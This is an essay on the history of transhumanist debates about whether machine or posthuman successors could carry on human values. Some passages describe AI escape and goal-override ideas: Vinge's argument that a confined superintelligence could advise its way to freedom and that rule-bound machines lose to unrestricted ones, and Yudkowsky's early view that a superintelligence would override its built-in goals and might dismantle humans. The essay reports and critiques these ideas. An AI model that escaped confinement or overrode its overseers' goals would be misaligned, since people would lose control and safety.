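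In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), More tests his theory against an argument by the philosopher Raymond Martin. Martin imagines a painless operation that would make you the person you most want to be, but the more it changed you, the more of your memories you would lose. He thinks most people would accept even if the change were so great that they ceased to exist, and concludes that people care more about becoming their ideal than about surviving. More agrees that many would have the operation but denies that it would usually end their lives. He argues that people's ideals reflect their values; someone who values honesty, for example, would not want to become an accomplished liar. The person who wakes up will therefore still have those values, and "our values form the core of our identity". More makes an exception for people whose desires are so poorly integrated that they hardly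 have values, and who might therefore choose an ideal that replaced them.

Much of this reply follows from the definition of values. If a desire that someone would discard on reflection was never one of their values, their ideal self will keep their values. Real people may not keep theirs as they change, because they change for many reasons besides reflection. More's claim is most likely to hold for people who choose each change with their ideals in mind.

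### A century of changes

Suppose a thirty-year-old doctor cares most about honesty and relieving suffering, and her main project is curing a painful disease. Over the next hundred years she replaces her organs and then, a few at a time, her neurons. She forgets her childhood and her first marriage. She was anxious and quick to anger, but she becomes calm and rather playful. She keeps her ideals but refines them. She once believed she must never lie, but now she allows herself a few merciful lies. Her concern for suffering, once limited to her patients, now includes animals.

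More declines to put numbers on his ranking, but invented ones can illustrate its effect. If the doctor keeps all her values and projects but loses 2 per cent of her remaining other original characteristics each year, she has about 13 per cent of those others left after a century. If the eight kinds of characteristic count equally, values and projects make up a quarter of the total, and about 35 per cent of the original doctor remains. If values and projects make up half the total, about 57 per cent remains. New abilities and interests do not reduce these figures, because More measures only how much of the earlier person survives in the later one.

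The doctor survives by either figure. More holds that a person persists as long as the changes come slowly enough for the mind to assimilate them by fitting each one in with everything else, and the doctor has a year to get used to each 2 per cent. Parfit's rule was that a person must keep at least half the usual psychological connections from one day to the next. More objects that someone who lost 40 per cent of their characteristics every day would satisfy this rule but have only about an eighth of them left after four days, and he doubts that any mind could go through this without falling apart.

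But by the same reasoning, she would also survive if she changed just as gradually into a swindler who enjoyed her patients' pain. More accepts that continuity is enough for a person to go on existing, even if connectedness eventually falls to zero, but he says people need not care equally about every future in which they exist. He compares two futures in which someone keeps 40 per cent of their present characteristics. In one they grow into the person they hoped to be, and in the other they lose their good nature and acquire traits that would make them shudder now. More thinks it reasonable to make greater sacrifices for the first, although the connectedness is the same. He calls this view Transformationism.

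His theory therefore separates surviving from having a future one can care about. Applying this distinction to a species would help with case A, in which our biological descendants have abhorrent values. If those descendants had developed from us by small steps, humanity would have survived in them, but in a form we had no reason to want.

### From one person to a species

More's dissertation is about individuals who transform themselves. Anyone who concludes that posthumans with human values would continue humanity must first assume that humanity has values in the sense that the doctor does. By White's test, a desire becomes a value by fitting with the other desires of the same mind. Humanity has no single mind, and its members want incompatible things. If the whole species took the pill, people would first have to agree on whose desires should decide which others to remove. Humanity resembles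 More's exceptional person with strong desires and weak values, who might choose to be replaced.

The values must also reach the successors in the right way. More imagines that Sarah plans to read all of Aristotle but gives up. Brian, who has never heard of her, later reads all of Aristotle. He does what she intended, but no psychological connection links them, because her intention did not cause his reading. In a second version, Dr Megalos learns that Sarah has given up and threatens to kill her unless she reads Aristotle. Her intention now helps to cause the reading, but it still does not count, because she reads to save her life. By this standard, aliens who had arrived at our values independently would not continue us, and neither would a machine that behaved well only because its owners would otherwise switch it off. Teaching is a better candidate, since a good teacher gets pupils to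 hold a value for themselves. But More requires a connection within one person's psychology, so someone would have to argue that a connection between teacher and pupil can also count.

Consent is a further difficulty, because no one can consent for a species. The doctor chose her changes, and More says that changes other people force on someone have a different significance from those the person initiates or at least integrates. In the Principles he rejects coercion even for the "good of the whole". But people who want to stay human would have to live among posthumans.

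More conceded that the operation might really replace some people, and said that if they chose it anyway, they would show that they cared more about their values continuing than about their own identity as a whole. To someone with that priority, it matters less who holds the values afterwards, so a pupil, a child or a machine might do nearly as well.

### Finney on culture and genes

Hal Finney, a programmer, applied the argument to the human species on the Extropians' list. On 12 November 1999 the economist Robin Hanson posted the opening of a story Bruce Sterling had written for *Nature*. In the story, an anthropologist named Marcia Raymo announces in 2380, after a ten-year search from Tibet to Brazil, that no human beings remain. She could clone as many as she liked from tissue in the laboratory, but says the species was known mainly for its "unique cultural activity".

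Finney (1999), in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, called the story refreshing. He thought its moral was that we should worry less about whether our descendants carry on our genetic code and more about whether "they carry on our culture". He thought we could easily understand Raymo, a posthuman, because she cared about extinct species as we do. He then accused his fellow Extropians of "a form of chauvinism", because they often treated any future that humans did not dominate as a failure. When they imagined a war between humans and machines, they automatically took the human side "without asking which group is more deserving morally".

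Raymo is an easy case, because Sterling gave her the curiosity and professional disappointments of a human scholar. But a posthuman, like Moravec's robots, could inherit our culture without caring about any of it. Finney presumably would not have wanted descendants to carry on all of human culture either, since it includes atrocities such as the Inquisition. More had listed culture among the things Extropians hoped to rise above. Finney needed to say which parts of it should survive, and any principle for choosing them would have to come from values.

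Hal Finney's question about which side deserves to win introduces a different standard. Glen Finney, replying to him, recalled Michael Moorcock's story of a hero whom humanity summons as its champion. The hero discovers that the humans are the monsters and their enemies, the Eldren, are much more civilised and humane, so he has to destroy his own people. The Eldren deserve to win, but they don't carry on human culture. If Hal Finney meant that people should side with whoever is morally better, a successor could have a claim on us without being our descendant in any sense, and sharing our values would count against it if humans were the monsters.

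Others on the list disagreed with him within hours. In the same thread, den Otter (1999) denied that either side could be more deserving. He wrote that morality is subjective and rests on "essentially arbitrary" personal goals, so the humans and the machines would each be right to defend their own interests. This view gives people a reason to resist machines that threaten them, but it does not require them to favour humans in general, since some people might want a kinder kind of being to survive. Finney's charge of chauvinism does not really apply to den Otter. When Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he counted human-level AIs, group minds and genetically engineered geniuses alike as "us", den Otter replied that he objected to "anyone or anything else" getting a head start, so he would have been just as worried by another human who became superintelligent before he did.

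Eric Watt Forste (1999) also replied to Finney, who had advised people to stop identifying so closely with their genetics and metabolism. Forste did not know whether the pattern in his synapses that he called "I" could be "neatly extricated" from his genetics and metabolism. The same doubt applies to culture, because people learn what courage or tenderness means partly by having bodies that can be hurt and held. A machine that learned the same words might attach different meanings to them.

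### The argument from children

Finney returned to the subject in January 2001, after Jim Fehlinger observed that many Extropians could calmly contemplate events that would horrify most people. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, gave the example of Yudkowsky, whom he remembered as saying that humanity's fate did not matter once it had produced a superintelligence. Fehlinger warned of an "unbridgeable gulf" between Singularitarians and everyone else, in a passage that Charlie Stross quoted in reply.

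Replying to Fehlinger on 16 January, Finney (2001) wrote that it doesn't matter much whether our descendants are "meat or metal". He asked why we should be horrified that we will die and our machines live on, when most people accept that they will die and their children live on. He argued that if we honour the children of our bodies but treat our "mind children" (Moravec's phrase) as a threat, we must love our bodies and hate our minds. He admitted that people have strong instincts to see a baby as a cute little creature and a robot as a "soulless monstrosity". But he called these reactions prejudices, and thought people could set them aside for a moment and notice the similarities.

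Set out in full, his argument has four premises:

1. Most people accept, without horror, that they will die and their children will live on.
2. Children are the offspring of our bodies, and intelligent machines would be the offspring of our minds.
3. No difference between the two kinds of offspring justifies accepting one as a successor and dreading the other. People react differently because of instinct and custom.
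4. People should have similar attitudes to cases that do not differ in any way that matters.

It follows that people should accept, without horror, that they will die and their machines will live on.

The argument is strongest for case C, machines that have grown up in human culture. Suppose such a machine learned to talk from people, argued with them, came to love some of their books and now wants to finish a cathedral that its teachers began. If Forste's doubt about bodies is unfounded, it is hard to see why being made of metal should make this machine a worse heir than a human child. More's account of the self supports Finney here, since it gives values and projects far more weight than the body.

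But the copy-making machine in case D is also an offspring of human minds. Engineers would have designed it, so it satisfies Finney's second premise as well as the cathedral builder does. If his third premise covered every machine that people might make, we would have to accept this one too, and it would take the cathedral apart for materials. The difference is that only the cathedral builder cares about something we care about, and what the machines are made of is irrelevant. To exclude the copy-making machine, Finney would have to restore his 1999 condition that descendants carry on our culture, and interpret it to mean that they care about what is good in it. His conclusion would then apply only to machines that meet this condition, and he gives no reason to expect that machines will meet it.

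The first premise also has limits. Parents are at peace with dying before their children partly because they expect the children to be decent people who will remember them. They would feel very differently about children who planned to murder them. Ordinarily, when parents die, their children and everyone else's children are still alive. If machines replaced humanity, the living children would die too and no more would be born. A parent can accept dying before their children and still be horrified by humanity's replacement, without being prejudiced against machines.

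### Fehlinger's and Goertzel's objections

Fehlinger replied later the same day that Moravec, whom Finney had relied on, had painted some "pretty scary pictures". As he remembered *Robot*, the first Exes to leave Earth would prey on later arrivals, as creatures do in a drop of pond water, and might eventually hold the Earth hostage. Samantha Atkins doubted that Moravec had said the Exes would lie in wait to blast newcomers. Fehlinger said that he had lent out his copy, but he thought Moravec had described something more like eating or enslaving them. Moravec's 1994 talk does include the eating. So Moravec, who had taught Finney to think of machines as children, also expected some posthumans to prey on others.

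Fehlinger also disputed Finney's explanation of the public's hostility. Finney believed that most people who laughed at Extropians had never heard the argument, and that more of them would accept it in time. Fehlinger remembered mentioning Arthur C. Clarke's chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" in class in about 1963. His teacher reacted with scorn, anger and, he thought, fear, and told the other children that such ideas were hogwash. Fehlinger suspected that it might never be possible, "or even desirable", to make this view of the future palatable to most people. He said he was presenting the Extropian position, not attacking it. Finney had called people's horror a prejudice that argument could remove. The horror does not prove them right, but some of it may be a sensible response to what Moravec described.

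Ben Goertzel had attacked the Extropians more directly a few months earlier. He shared their enthusiasm for technology and their belief that evolution will not end with humanity, and he found their writings fascinating, but he found compassion missing in *The Extropian Creed*. He quoted a 1993 exchange in which the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of robots. Moravec said that it doesn't matter what people do, because they will be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that only what is left over matters in the long run. When Dery said that he would not compare extinct reptiles to people at the bottom of society, Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel accepted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he still imagined future despots who sold air by the cubic metre and cited the Extropians to argue that killing humans made little difference, because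 they would become obsolete anyway.

Goertzel had tried to raise the matter on the list itself in the mid-1990s. He suggested that compassion, meaning feeling what others feel and selflessly acting for their good, was an ethical universal, though different cultures and species might express it differently. Members replied with some abuse and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. They then returned to their previous conversation, and Goertzel let his thirty free days on the list run out.

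Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist and committed Extropian, once told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate. Yet Chislenko was unfailingly generous, especially to young researchers, and gave his own ideas away free online. Goertzel treats this as a central contradiction in the movement. It is also a problem for anyone who wants machines to inherit human values, because people don't always act on the principles they state. A machine that learned from Chislenko's arguments about air would treat people much worse than one that learned from his behaviour.

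Goertzel was not quite fair to More, who had written in 1996 of a benevolent attitude towards "all those who respect our rights" and had expanded on benevolence in 1998. But More described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, without any obligation to sacrifice one's own interests, and he recommended it partly because people tend to return it. Goertzel wanted people to care about others whether or not they got anything in return.

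The difference would matter to anyone living alongside posthumans. People who are roughly equal can usually repay a kindness, so More's benevolence might serve them well, but a posthuman with a million times our abilities would gain almost nothing from our goodwill. Goertzel hoped that the compassionate core he saw in human beings would carry over into the transhuman age and outlive the human body. He did not object to successors without human bodies, as long as they were compassionate, and he called for "a humanist transhumanism" to replace the Extropian version.

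## 1993 to 2001: Singularitarians who trusted greater intelligence to be good

Goertzel hoped that compassion would outlive the human body, but he did not explain how anyone could make sure of it. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already told a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon end the human era. He doubted that people could prevent this, so he asked whether they could guide events well enough to survive.

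### Vinge on guiding the Singularity

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large computer networks and their users, in people working very closely with machines, or in people with biologically improved brains. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected bans to fail because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that if one country forbade it, someone else would get it first.

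The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, either physically or with built-in rules, and safely use their results. Vinge rejected both methods. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of helpful advice that would also happen to set them free. He also argued that built-in rules like Asimov's laws, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. This is a serious objection to Moravec's plan to write corporate law into the motives of automated companies. A company without those motives might outcompete the others, unless they could band together against it as Moravec hoped.

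Vinge thought extinction was possible but might not be the scariest outcome. Posthuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components, some with a single-minded dedication that we would treat as mental illness, and these could be the closest things left to human beings. Vinge also recalled I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which you treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it, and he admitted that its benefit was hard to state. The rule would give a self-interested superintelligence a reason to be kind only if it expected to meet a greater intelligence that would reward its kindness.

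Even so, Vinge wrote, "we are the initiators". Small actions could have large effects, and people could still choose some of the initial conditions, though they might not know which choice was right. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly revised version for *Whole Earth Review*, he said that the best hope was for humans to become their own successors, because their knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice followed. They might do this through intelligence amplification, using better networks and interfaces until a person and a computer together counted as superhuman. But he was not sure that this was safer than building an AI. He thought that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon", since evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. The first amplified people could also form a sinister elite.

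Vinge also doubted that amplified people would stay close to the people they had been. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would resemble a loop of tape, while one that kept growing might have little fellow-feeling for its original self. He thought the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds, would no longer fit if minds could copy and merge parts of themselves. He still expected certain notions of ethics to apply, and he told readers that much of what they value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. But those are capacities, and the copy-making machine of case D could have all three.

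In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea. One contributor, the novelist David Brin, asked whether people could design artificial successors to think of themselves as human. This is a weaker demand than shared values, since a machine that thought of itself as human could still be as cruel as the worst of us. But a machine that saw us as its ancestors might at least take an interest in our welfare. Hanson objected to Vinge's claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. Goldfish cannot understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly, but people can, and they already know a good deal about minds in general. If Hanson was right, people can work out something about what a successor would want before they build it.

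### Yudkowsky's argument from the justification of goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky came across an earlier description of the Singularity by Vinge as a teenager. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he immediately agreed with it and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians' list dated 18 November, he announced a web page called "Staring into the Singularity". The page argued that people cannot comprehend minds more intelligent than their own, so discussing life after the Singularity is futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

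Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave a rough calculation of how soon that might be. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research themselves, he reasoned, each doubling will still take eighteen months of their own time, but only half as many calendar months as the doubling before it. The first takes eighteen calendar months, the next nine and the one after that four and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and current computers at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and adding the three years gives a date of about 2025. He called these arguments "totally implausible" as they stood, since bacteria also double, yet a dish of them does not outweigh the world in four days.

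Yudkowsky's December 1996 posts to the list are better evidence of what he believed at the time than "Staring into the Singularity". A commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a page on the forum LessWrong, could find no version of that essay older than one updated in 2000. In the fullest post, on 3 December, Yudkowsky explained why he expected superhuman minds, which he called Powers, to be ethical.

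Yudkowsky began with how minds use goals. Someone might decide to cross the room for a tissue to blow their nose, and want to blow their nose to stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, they no longer have a reason to cross the room, so it is useful to be able to ask why one is doing something. Anyone who keeps asking will eventually reach a goal that came from evolution or upbringing, such as avoiding unpleasant sensations. Yudkowsky thought that evolution had produced such goals without justifying them, and that a chain of reasons could end properly only in a goal that justified itself. He called this goal the Meaning of Life. He compared it to a First Cause, which would need no earlier cause, and expected it to be the same for every observer.

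His argument has five steps:

1. A mind benefits from being able to question the justification of its goals.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will question all of them, including any that its makers gave it.
3. It will then look for a goal that justifies itself, and any such goal holds for every mind.
4. Greater intelligence makes a mind more likely to find that goal, and to find it sooner.
5. The mind will let that goal, or the search for it, override its built-in goals.

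It follows that a superintelligence will be ethical, whoever builds it and whatever they first tell it to do.

Yudkowsky was least sure of the last step. A day earlier he had admitted that he could not rule out Powers that ignored ethics. Whether a Power obeyed the ethics it had worked out would depend on how far it could redesign itself and how its pleasure centres fitted into the rest of its mind. He cited people who join nunneries as evidence that a goal someone considers higher can override even the instinct to reproduce. He believed that any Power intelligent enough to be a serious threat to humanity would obey the Meaning of Life, but he offered this only as his "professional opinion".

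The second step has a deeper problem. Crossing the room is a mistake only because the person's higher goal is to have a tissue, and they already have one. A mind's highest goal has no goal above it, so it can't be a mistake in this way. The copy-making machine could question every detail of its factories, and get much better at making copies as a result, without ever having a reason to question copying. It might understand that evolution, or an engineer, had given it an arbitrary goal, but this would trouble it only if it already wanted its goals to be justified, as Yudkowsky did.

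### The Interim Meaning of Life and the case against rules

Yudkowsky did not claim to know the Meaning of Life. He had "formulated the Interim Meaning" because he could not solve the problem himself, and on 3 December he worded it as finding the Meaning by way of the Singularity. Greater intelligence would be useful for discovering any ultimate goal, so someone who doesn't know the goal should first create greater intelligence. Yudkowsky thought a Power could reason the same way and could therefore behave ethically while it was still searching for the Meaning.

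This also explains why he opposed Laws of Robotics. If a Power becomes ethical by letting a justified goal override its built-in ones, a built-in rule it cannot override might prevent it from doing right. He warned that such rules could backfire badly. In his 1998 comments on Vinge, he added that the words in an imposed goal can change their meaning as a machine rewrites itself. A machine ordered to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. He preferred a machine whose goals rested entirely on reasoning, because if the reasoning broke down, its goals would collapse and it would stop.

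Vinge and Yudkowsky both rejected rules, but for nearly opposite reasons. Vinge thought rules might make a machine safe and that competitors would therefore leave them out, while Yudkowsky thought the machine would be safer without them. His worry about words was reasonable, and any later attempt to give machines human values would have to address it. But if a machine never looks for a justified goal, leaving out the rules removes a protection without replacing it.

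### The "Singularity-worship" thread

Yudkowsky wrote his December posts during a quarrel about the Singularity. On 30 November he had told the list that bringing people back from cryonic storage would cost nothing, because all costs would effectively be zero after the Singularity. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, replied on 2 December that he hated "this silly meme". He complained that many Extropians thought the Singularity was inevitable and easy, though he saw no better evidence for it than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. He also thought it was wishful thinking to expect it to solve every problem. Forste (1996) gave the thread its name with *Singularity-worship*, in which he pretended to confuse the Singularity with the Rapture. He added that even people who agreed on what the word meant disagreed about whether it would be a good thing. James Rogers, another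 member, thought the Singularity gave people an excuse to do nothing.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying people had misunderstood him. He distinguished problems to solve before the Singularity, such as how to enhance intelligence, from those that smarter minds could deal with afterwards, and he put the ethics of the Powers in the second group. He said people needed to know whether the Powers would be ethical only so far as it affected what they did now, and his answer was "of course". But few questions affect what people do now more than this one. If the Powers might not be ethical, people have an excellent reason to find out before they build one, and the advice to reach the Singularity as fast as possible is reckless. His confidence about how a superhuman mind would treat us is also hard to reconcile with his other main claim, that nobody can imagine how such a mind thinks.

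Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, concentrated on objective value. Yudkowsky had said that the presence of Powers would not make our lives less valuable, and Sullivan asked who was doing the valuing. He valued his own life almost infinitely and a million strangers rather little, and he saw no reason why a Power should share his estimate. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," he wrote. After Yudkowsky had given his full argument, Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could assume that a Power that found the Meaning would be ethical without knowing what the Meaning was. The answer depends on what "ethical" means. If it means doing whatever is objectively right, a Power that follows the Meaning is ethical by definition, but the word no longer reassures people. If it means treating people decently, Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that the Meaning requires this. He said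 he had unpublished reasons for believing that human lives have meaning.

Another correspondent objected that "self-justifying" is an empty term, because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky replied on 5 December that reference is also a relation, yet some sentences refer to themselves. This is a fair answer to the charge that the term makes no sense, but it doesn't show that any goal fits the description. By February 1997 Yudkowsky was less confident that such a goal existed. He wrote that consciousness and the universe plainly exist and need explaining, but that he could point to nothing comparable in ethics. He therefore suggested that future minds might have to engineer an objective, self-justifying goal, and he put their chance of success at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on his mood. Five days later he still denied that an evolved preference could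 settle the matter. He asked why survival should be the Meaning of Life just because genes happen to give it a value of plus 42, when a value of minus 42 would have made the Meaning of Life death.

On 28 December Hara Ra had remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology. The comparison fits in one respect, since believers have long had to ask whether God's goodness is anything they would recognise as good. But Yudkowsky was also proposing that people build the Powers, so people would be responsible for the result.

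Members also disagreed about whether the idea of a sudden Singularity would motivate people. Peter McCluskey found it motivating because he could more easily imagine one person deciding whether friendly or hostile beings dominated the future. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would find such a responsibility paralysing and would leave the matter to politicians. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (August 1997), Yudkowsky conceded that the idea could make people passive. A professor trying to produce more efficient chickens had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and considered retiring because everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by saying that better chickens would feed more people and so help to bring the Singularity about.

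Sandberg replied that people would be less passive if they understood that they could influence what kind of Singularity happened. A small elite might leave everyone else behind, everybody might merge into one mind, or many new kinds of beings might appear at once, and individual choices would make each outcome more or less likely. In January 1999 he said that he did not believe the Singularity was inevitable and had no view on whether he wanted it. Both remarks reopen Vinge's question about guidance. Yudkowsky's argument had made that question seem unnecessary, because if every route leads to an ethical superintelligence, it hardly matters who gets there first or what they want.

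### Spare atoms and the "Shiva-Singularity"

In his post of 3 December, Yudkowsky concluded that the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had none, he wrote, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied that he did care.

Their disagreement greatly affects whether one should hurry towards the Singularity. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described what might happen under the bleakest of three possibilities. A superintelligence that became certain that all goals were worthless would lose its interim goals and become inactive.

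| What is objectively true | What a superintelligence might do | Yudkowsky's response | Sullivan's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lives matter | Keep people alive and perhaps enhance them | Welcome it | Welcome it |
| Something matters, but human lives do not | Use people's atoms for something better | Accept it | Regard it as a catastrophe |
| Nothing matters | Stop acting altogether | Be indifferent | Regret any deaths on the way |

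In Yudkowsky's view, nothing would be lost if the last possibility were true, so he says in *Singularity Analysis* that it cancels out of the calculation of what to do. In the other two, a superintelligence does the right thing. Anyone who cares about people whether or not the universe gives a reason to has to count the deaths as losses. That person might still favour the Singularity, but only after estimating how likely each possibility is.

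In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one himself. By September 1998 he still believed they would be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for simple efficiency, even if humanity posed no threat. He said that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent. He wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity was certain to die within a billion years, and asked whether it would be so horrible for it to die "giving birth to something greater".

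In *The Singularitarian Principles*, under the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined knowing for a fact that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including himself and all other Singularitarians. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and suggested that even this might be a goal all of humanity could share. He thought dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war fought with nanotechnology. He found it much less attractive than a future in which everyone flourished, and he mentioned it partly to make it less frightening.

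Yudkowsky also thought that humanity could not simply decline the choice. If the species survived another thousand years, he argued, somebody would eventually build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever the safeguards. Somebody might also build a superweapon first, and an intelligence, unlike a superweapon, could have a conscience. Many people then alive would die of old age during a delay, and he wanted his four living grandparents to see the Singularity. Enforcing a delay would require coercion, which might drive research into secret laboratories in rogue states.

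These arguments support building a superintelligence that might save people. They don't apply to the Shiva case, in which the grandparents die too. The comparison with old age has the same flaw as Finney's comparison with children, because people who die of old age usually leave others alive. Even if humanity must end within a billion years, an early end would prevent the births of all the generations that could have lived in between.

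### Objective value instead of shared values

The value criterion would have excluded many of the successors that Yudkowsky was prepared to accept. Under that criterion, a successor must care about what we care about, or would care about on reflection, whereas Yudkowsky's test was whether it would do what was objectively right. In the *Principles* he considers superintelligences that break people up for atoms because human beings have no intrinsic meaning under the superintelligences' goals, and says that perhaps "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong". He adds that if someone enhanced us until we understood the issues, we would agree and commit suicide.

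That last remark treats our agreement as a result of the successor being right, although it sounds like an appeal to what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thought the successor would be right even if nobody ever enhanced us enough to see it. Under the value criterion, by contrast, the successor is ours because we would agree with it on reflection. He also trusted human reflection much less than an advocate of shared values must, because he thought that we are too unintelligent to reach the answer and that much of what we start from is arbitrary.

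If a successor has to share human values, its builders must find out what people value and instill those values in the machine. They can skip this work if the successor instead has to serve an objective good that intelligence will discover, since they need only make it intelligent and leave it free to question its goals. Moral realism alone does not justify this shortcut, because a machine could know every moral truth and still have no desire to act on any of them.

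Yudkowsky's principle of Intelligence provides a further argument for trusting greater intelligence. A hunter-gatherer could not have predicted Socrates, and Socrates could not have predicted the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky knew that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and he expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered. Even a clever argument against trusting intelligence relies on intelligence. This is a good reason to be modest about present opinions, but the people who improved on their predecessors' morals already cared about fairness or suffering and learned to apply that concern more widely. We can infer little from their history about a mind that starts without any such concern.

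Yudkowsky treated a successor's intelligence chiefly as evidence that it would find the good and serve it, although he came close to merging intelligence with goodness when he called intelligence "the essence of morality". Under the capacity criterion, by contrast, a successor is acceptable merely because it can reason as we do. Yudkowsky's standard is closer to Finney's question about which side deserves to win a war between humans and machines, except that Yudkowsky thought he could usually tell in advance.

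### Globalism and Apotheosis

The *Principles* require Singularitarians to work to bring about the Singularity and, under the principle of Globalism, to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, whatever they believe it will be. Someone who expects the first upload to take control of the universe and wants to be that upload is trying to cause a Singularity, but Yudkowsky calls such a person a posthumanist rather than a Singularitarian. Singularitarians may hope to become gods if they believe that godhood is open to all, and they may expect humanity to be exterminated if they expect to die too.

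Yudkowsky compared this with libertarianism. People can support liberty for selfish reasons, but someone who wants it only for himself is not a libertarian. He made Globalism part of the definition because he feared that people who wanted a private Singularity would take over the word, and that critics would then correctly call the movement Nazis. The rule excludes a master race, but it does not provide consent, because a person who is willing to die with everyone else has no more right than anyone else to decide that everyone should die. Another principle, Nonsuppression, rejects using coercion to stop the development of dangerous technologies, so people who objected to the Singularity would have had to persuade its builders.

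Yudkowsky knew that many people would object. On 1 December 1996 a member of the list warned him that people want to be in control and do not want a juggernaut to run over them. He could think of no way round this "without just plain lying", although he promised to present the matter nicely. On uploading, he said that anyone who still wanted a physical body after becoming superintelligent could undoubtedly keep one. The decision would then be made by a superintelligent mind very different from the person who first had doubts.

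The principle of Apotheosis is much warmer. It describes a future in which every human being can grow without end in mind, intelligence and strength of personality, and perhaps join an adventure nobody can yet conceive of. Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he was working to permanently end death, cruelty, poverty and the world's other miseries. This aim had brought him to the subject. He wanted to save everyone, but he believed he had no right to want this if it conflicted with the ultimate good. His readiness to accept extinction came from that belief rather than from the contempt for people that Goertzel might have suspected.

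In 1996 he had written that he would not care what happened to people if their lives had no objective meaning. In the *Principles* he writes instead that if morality has no objective formulation, Apotheosis is the meaning he would choose. This is something like Sullivan's position, at least as a fallback. On this view, a successor could no longer justify depriving people of that future by showing that nothing mattered.

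Yudkowsky dated the *Principles* 1 January 2000 but revised them on 19 April 2001, and the revised text contains opinions from different stages of his thinking. The passage on the Shiva-Singularity closely resembles what he had written in 1998. Other passages mention Friendly AI, his term for AI designed to be benevolent. Under Apotheosis he recalls once being sure that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical and that its ethics would amount to kindness and love. He still calls the first claim "probably true" but now calls the second "unknown", and he adds that the invention of Friendly AI has made things more complicated. Under Globalism he says that a Friendly AI might respect the choices of all sentient minds, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on its design.

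The revision also mentions the Singularity Institute, an organisation for building such an AI. A note Yudkowsky added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) dates the institute's creation to July 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published, he no longer left the machine to discover benevolence. Instead, he described the design features its programmers would have to supply.

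## 1998 to 2005: Bostrom and the transhumanist movement make values explicit

While Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to discover what matters, other transhumanists were writing down their own values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom explains that they also wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. He credits the Extropians with bringing scattered groups together, though as a founder of the WTA he was not a neutral historian of the Extropians. By 2005 the WTA had about 3,000 members from more than a hundred countries.

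The association's members had different ethical views. Pearce wanted to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering, while many transhumanists had less sweeping aims. The association therefore began with two documents that most members could accept. One was the *Transhumanist Declaration*, a concise statement of principles that included support for the well-being of all sentience, in machines and animals as well as humans. A later version appears in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013), credited to "Various". The principle of concern for all sentience covers whom people should care about, without specifying what a successor should value.

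The second document, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, was longer and more philosophical. (The Extropy Institute had an FAQ of the same name.) More than fifty people commented on drafts of the first version. Bostrom (2003) thoroughly revised the FAQ for version 2.1, and Yudkowsky helped him edit the entire text.

### What the FAQ values in human beings

In the FAQ, Bostrom says that "our aspirations and ideals, our experiences, and the kinds of lives we lead" define what is valuable about us, rather than our shape or the details of our biology. This rejects the lineage criterion as a measure of value, but shared values are only part of what replaces it. The value criterion covers aspirations and ideals. Experiences require consciousness, which belongs to the capacity criterion. Kinds of life include friendship and bringing up children, which depend on a society as well as on a mind. A successor could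 have some of these without the others. An unconscious machine that worked faithfully for human ideals would have no experiences, while a colony of uploads in permanent, unvarying bliss would have experiences but no aspirations.

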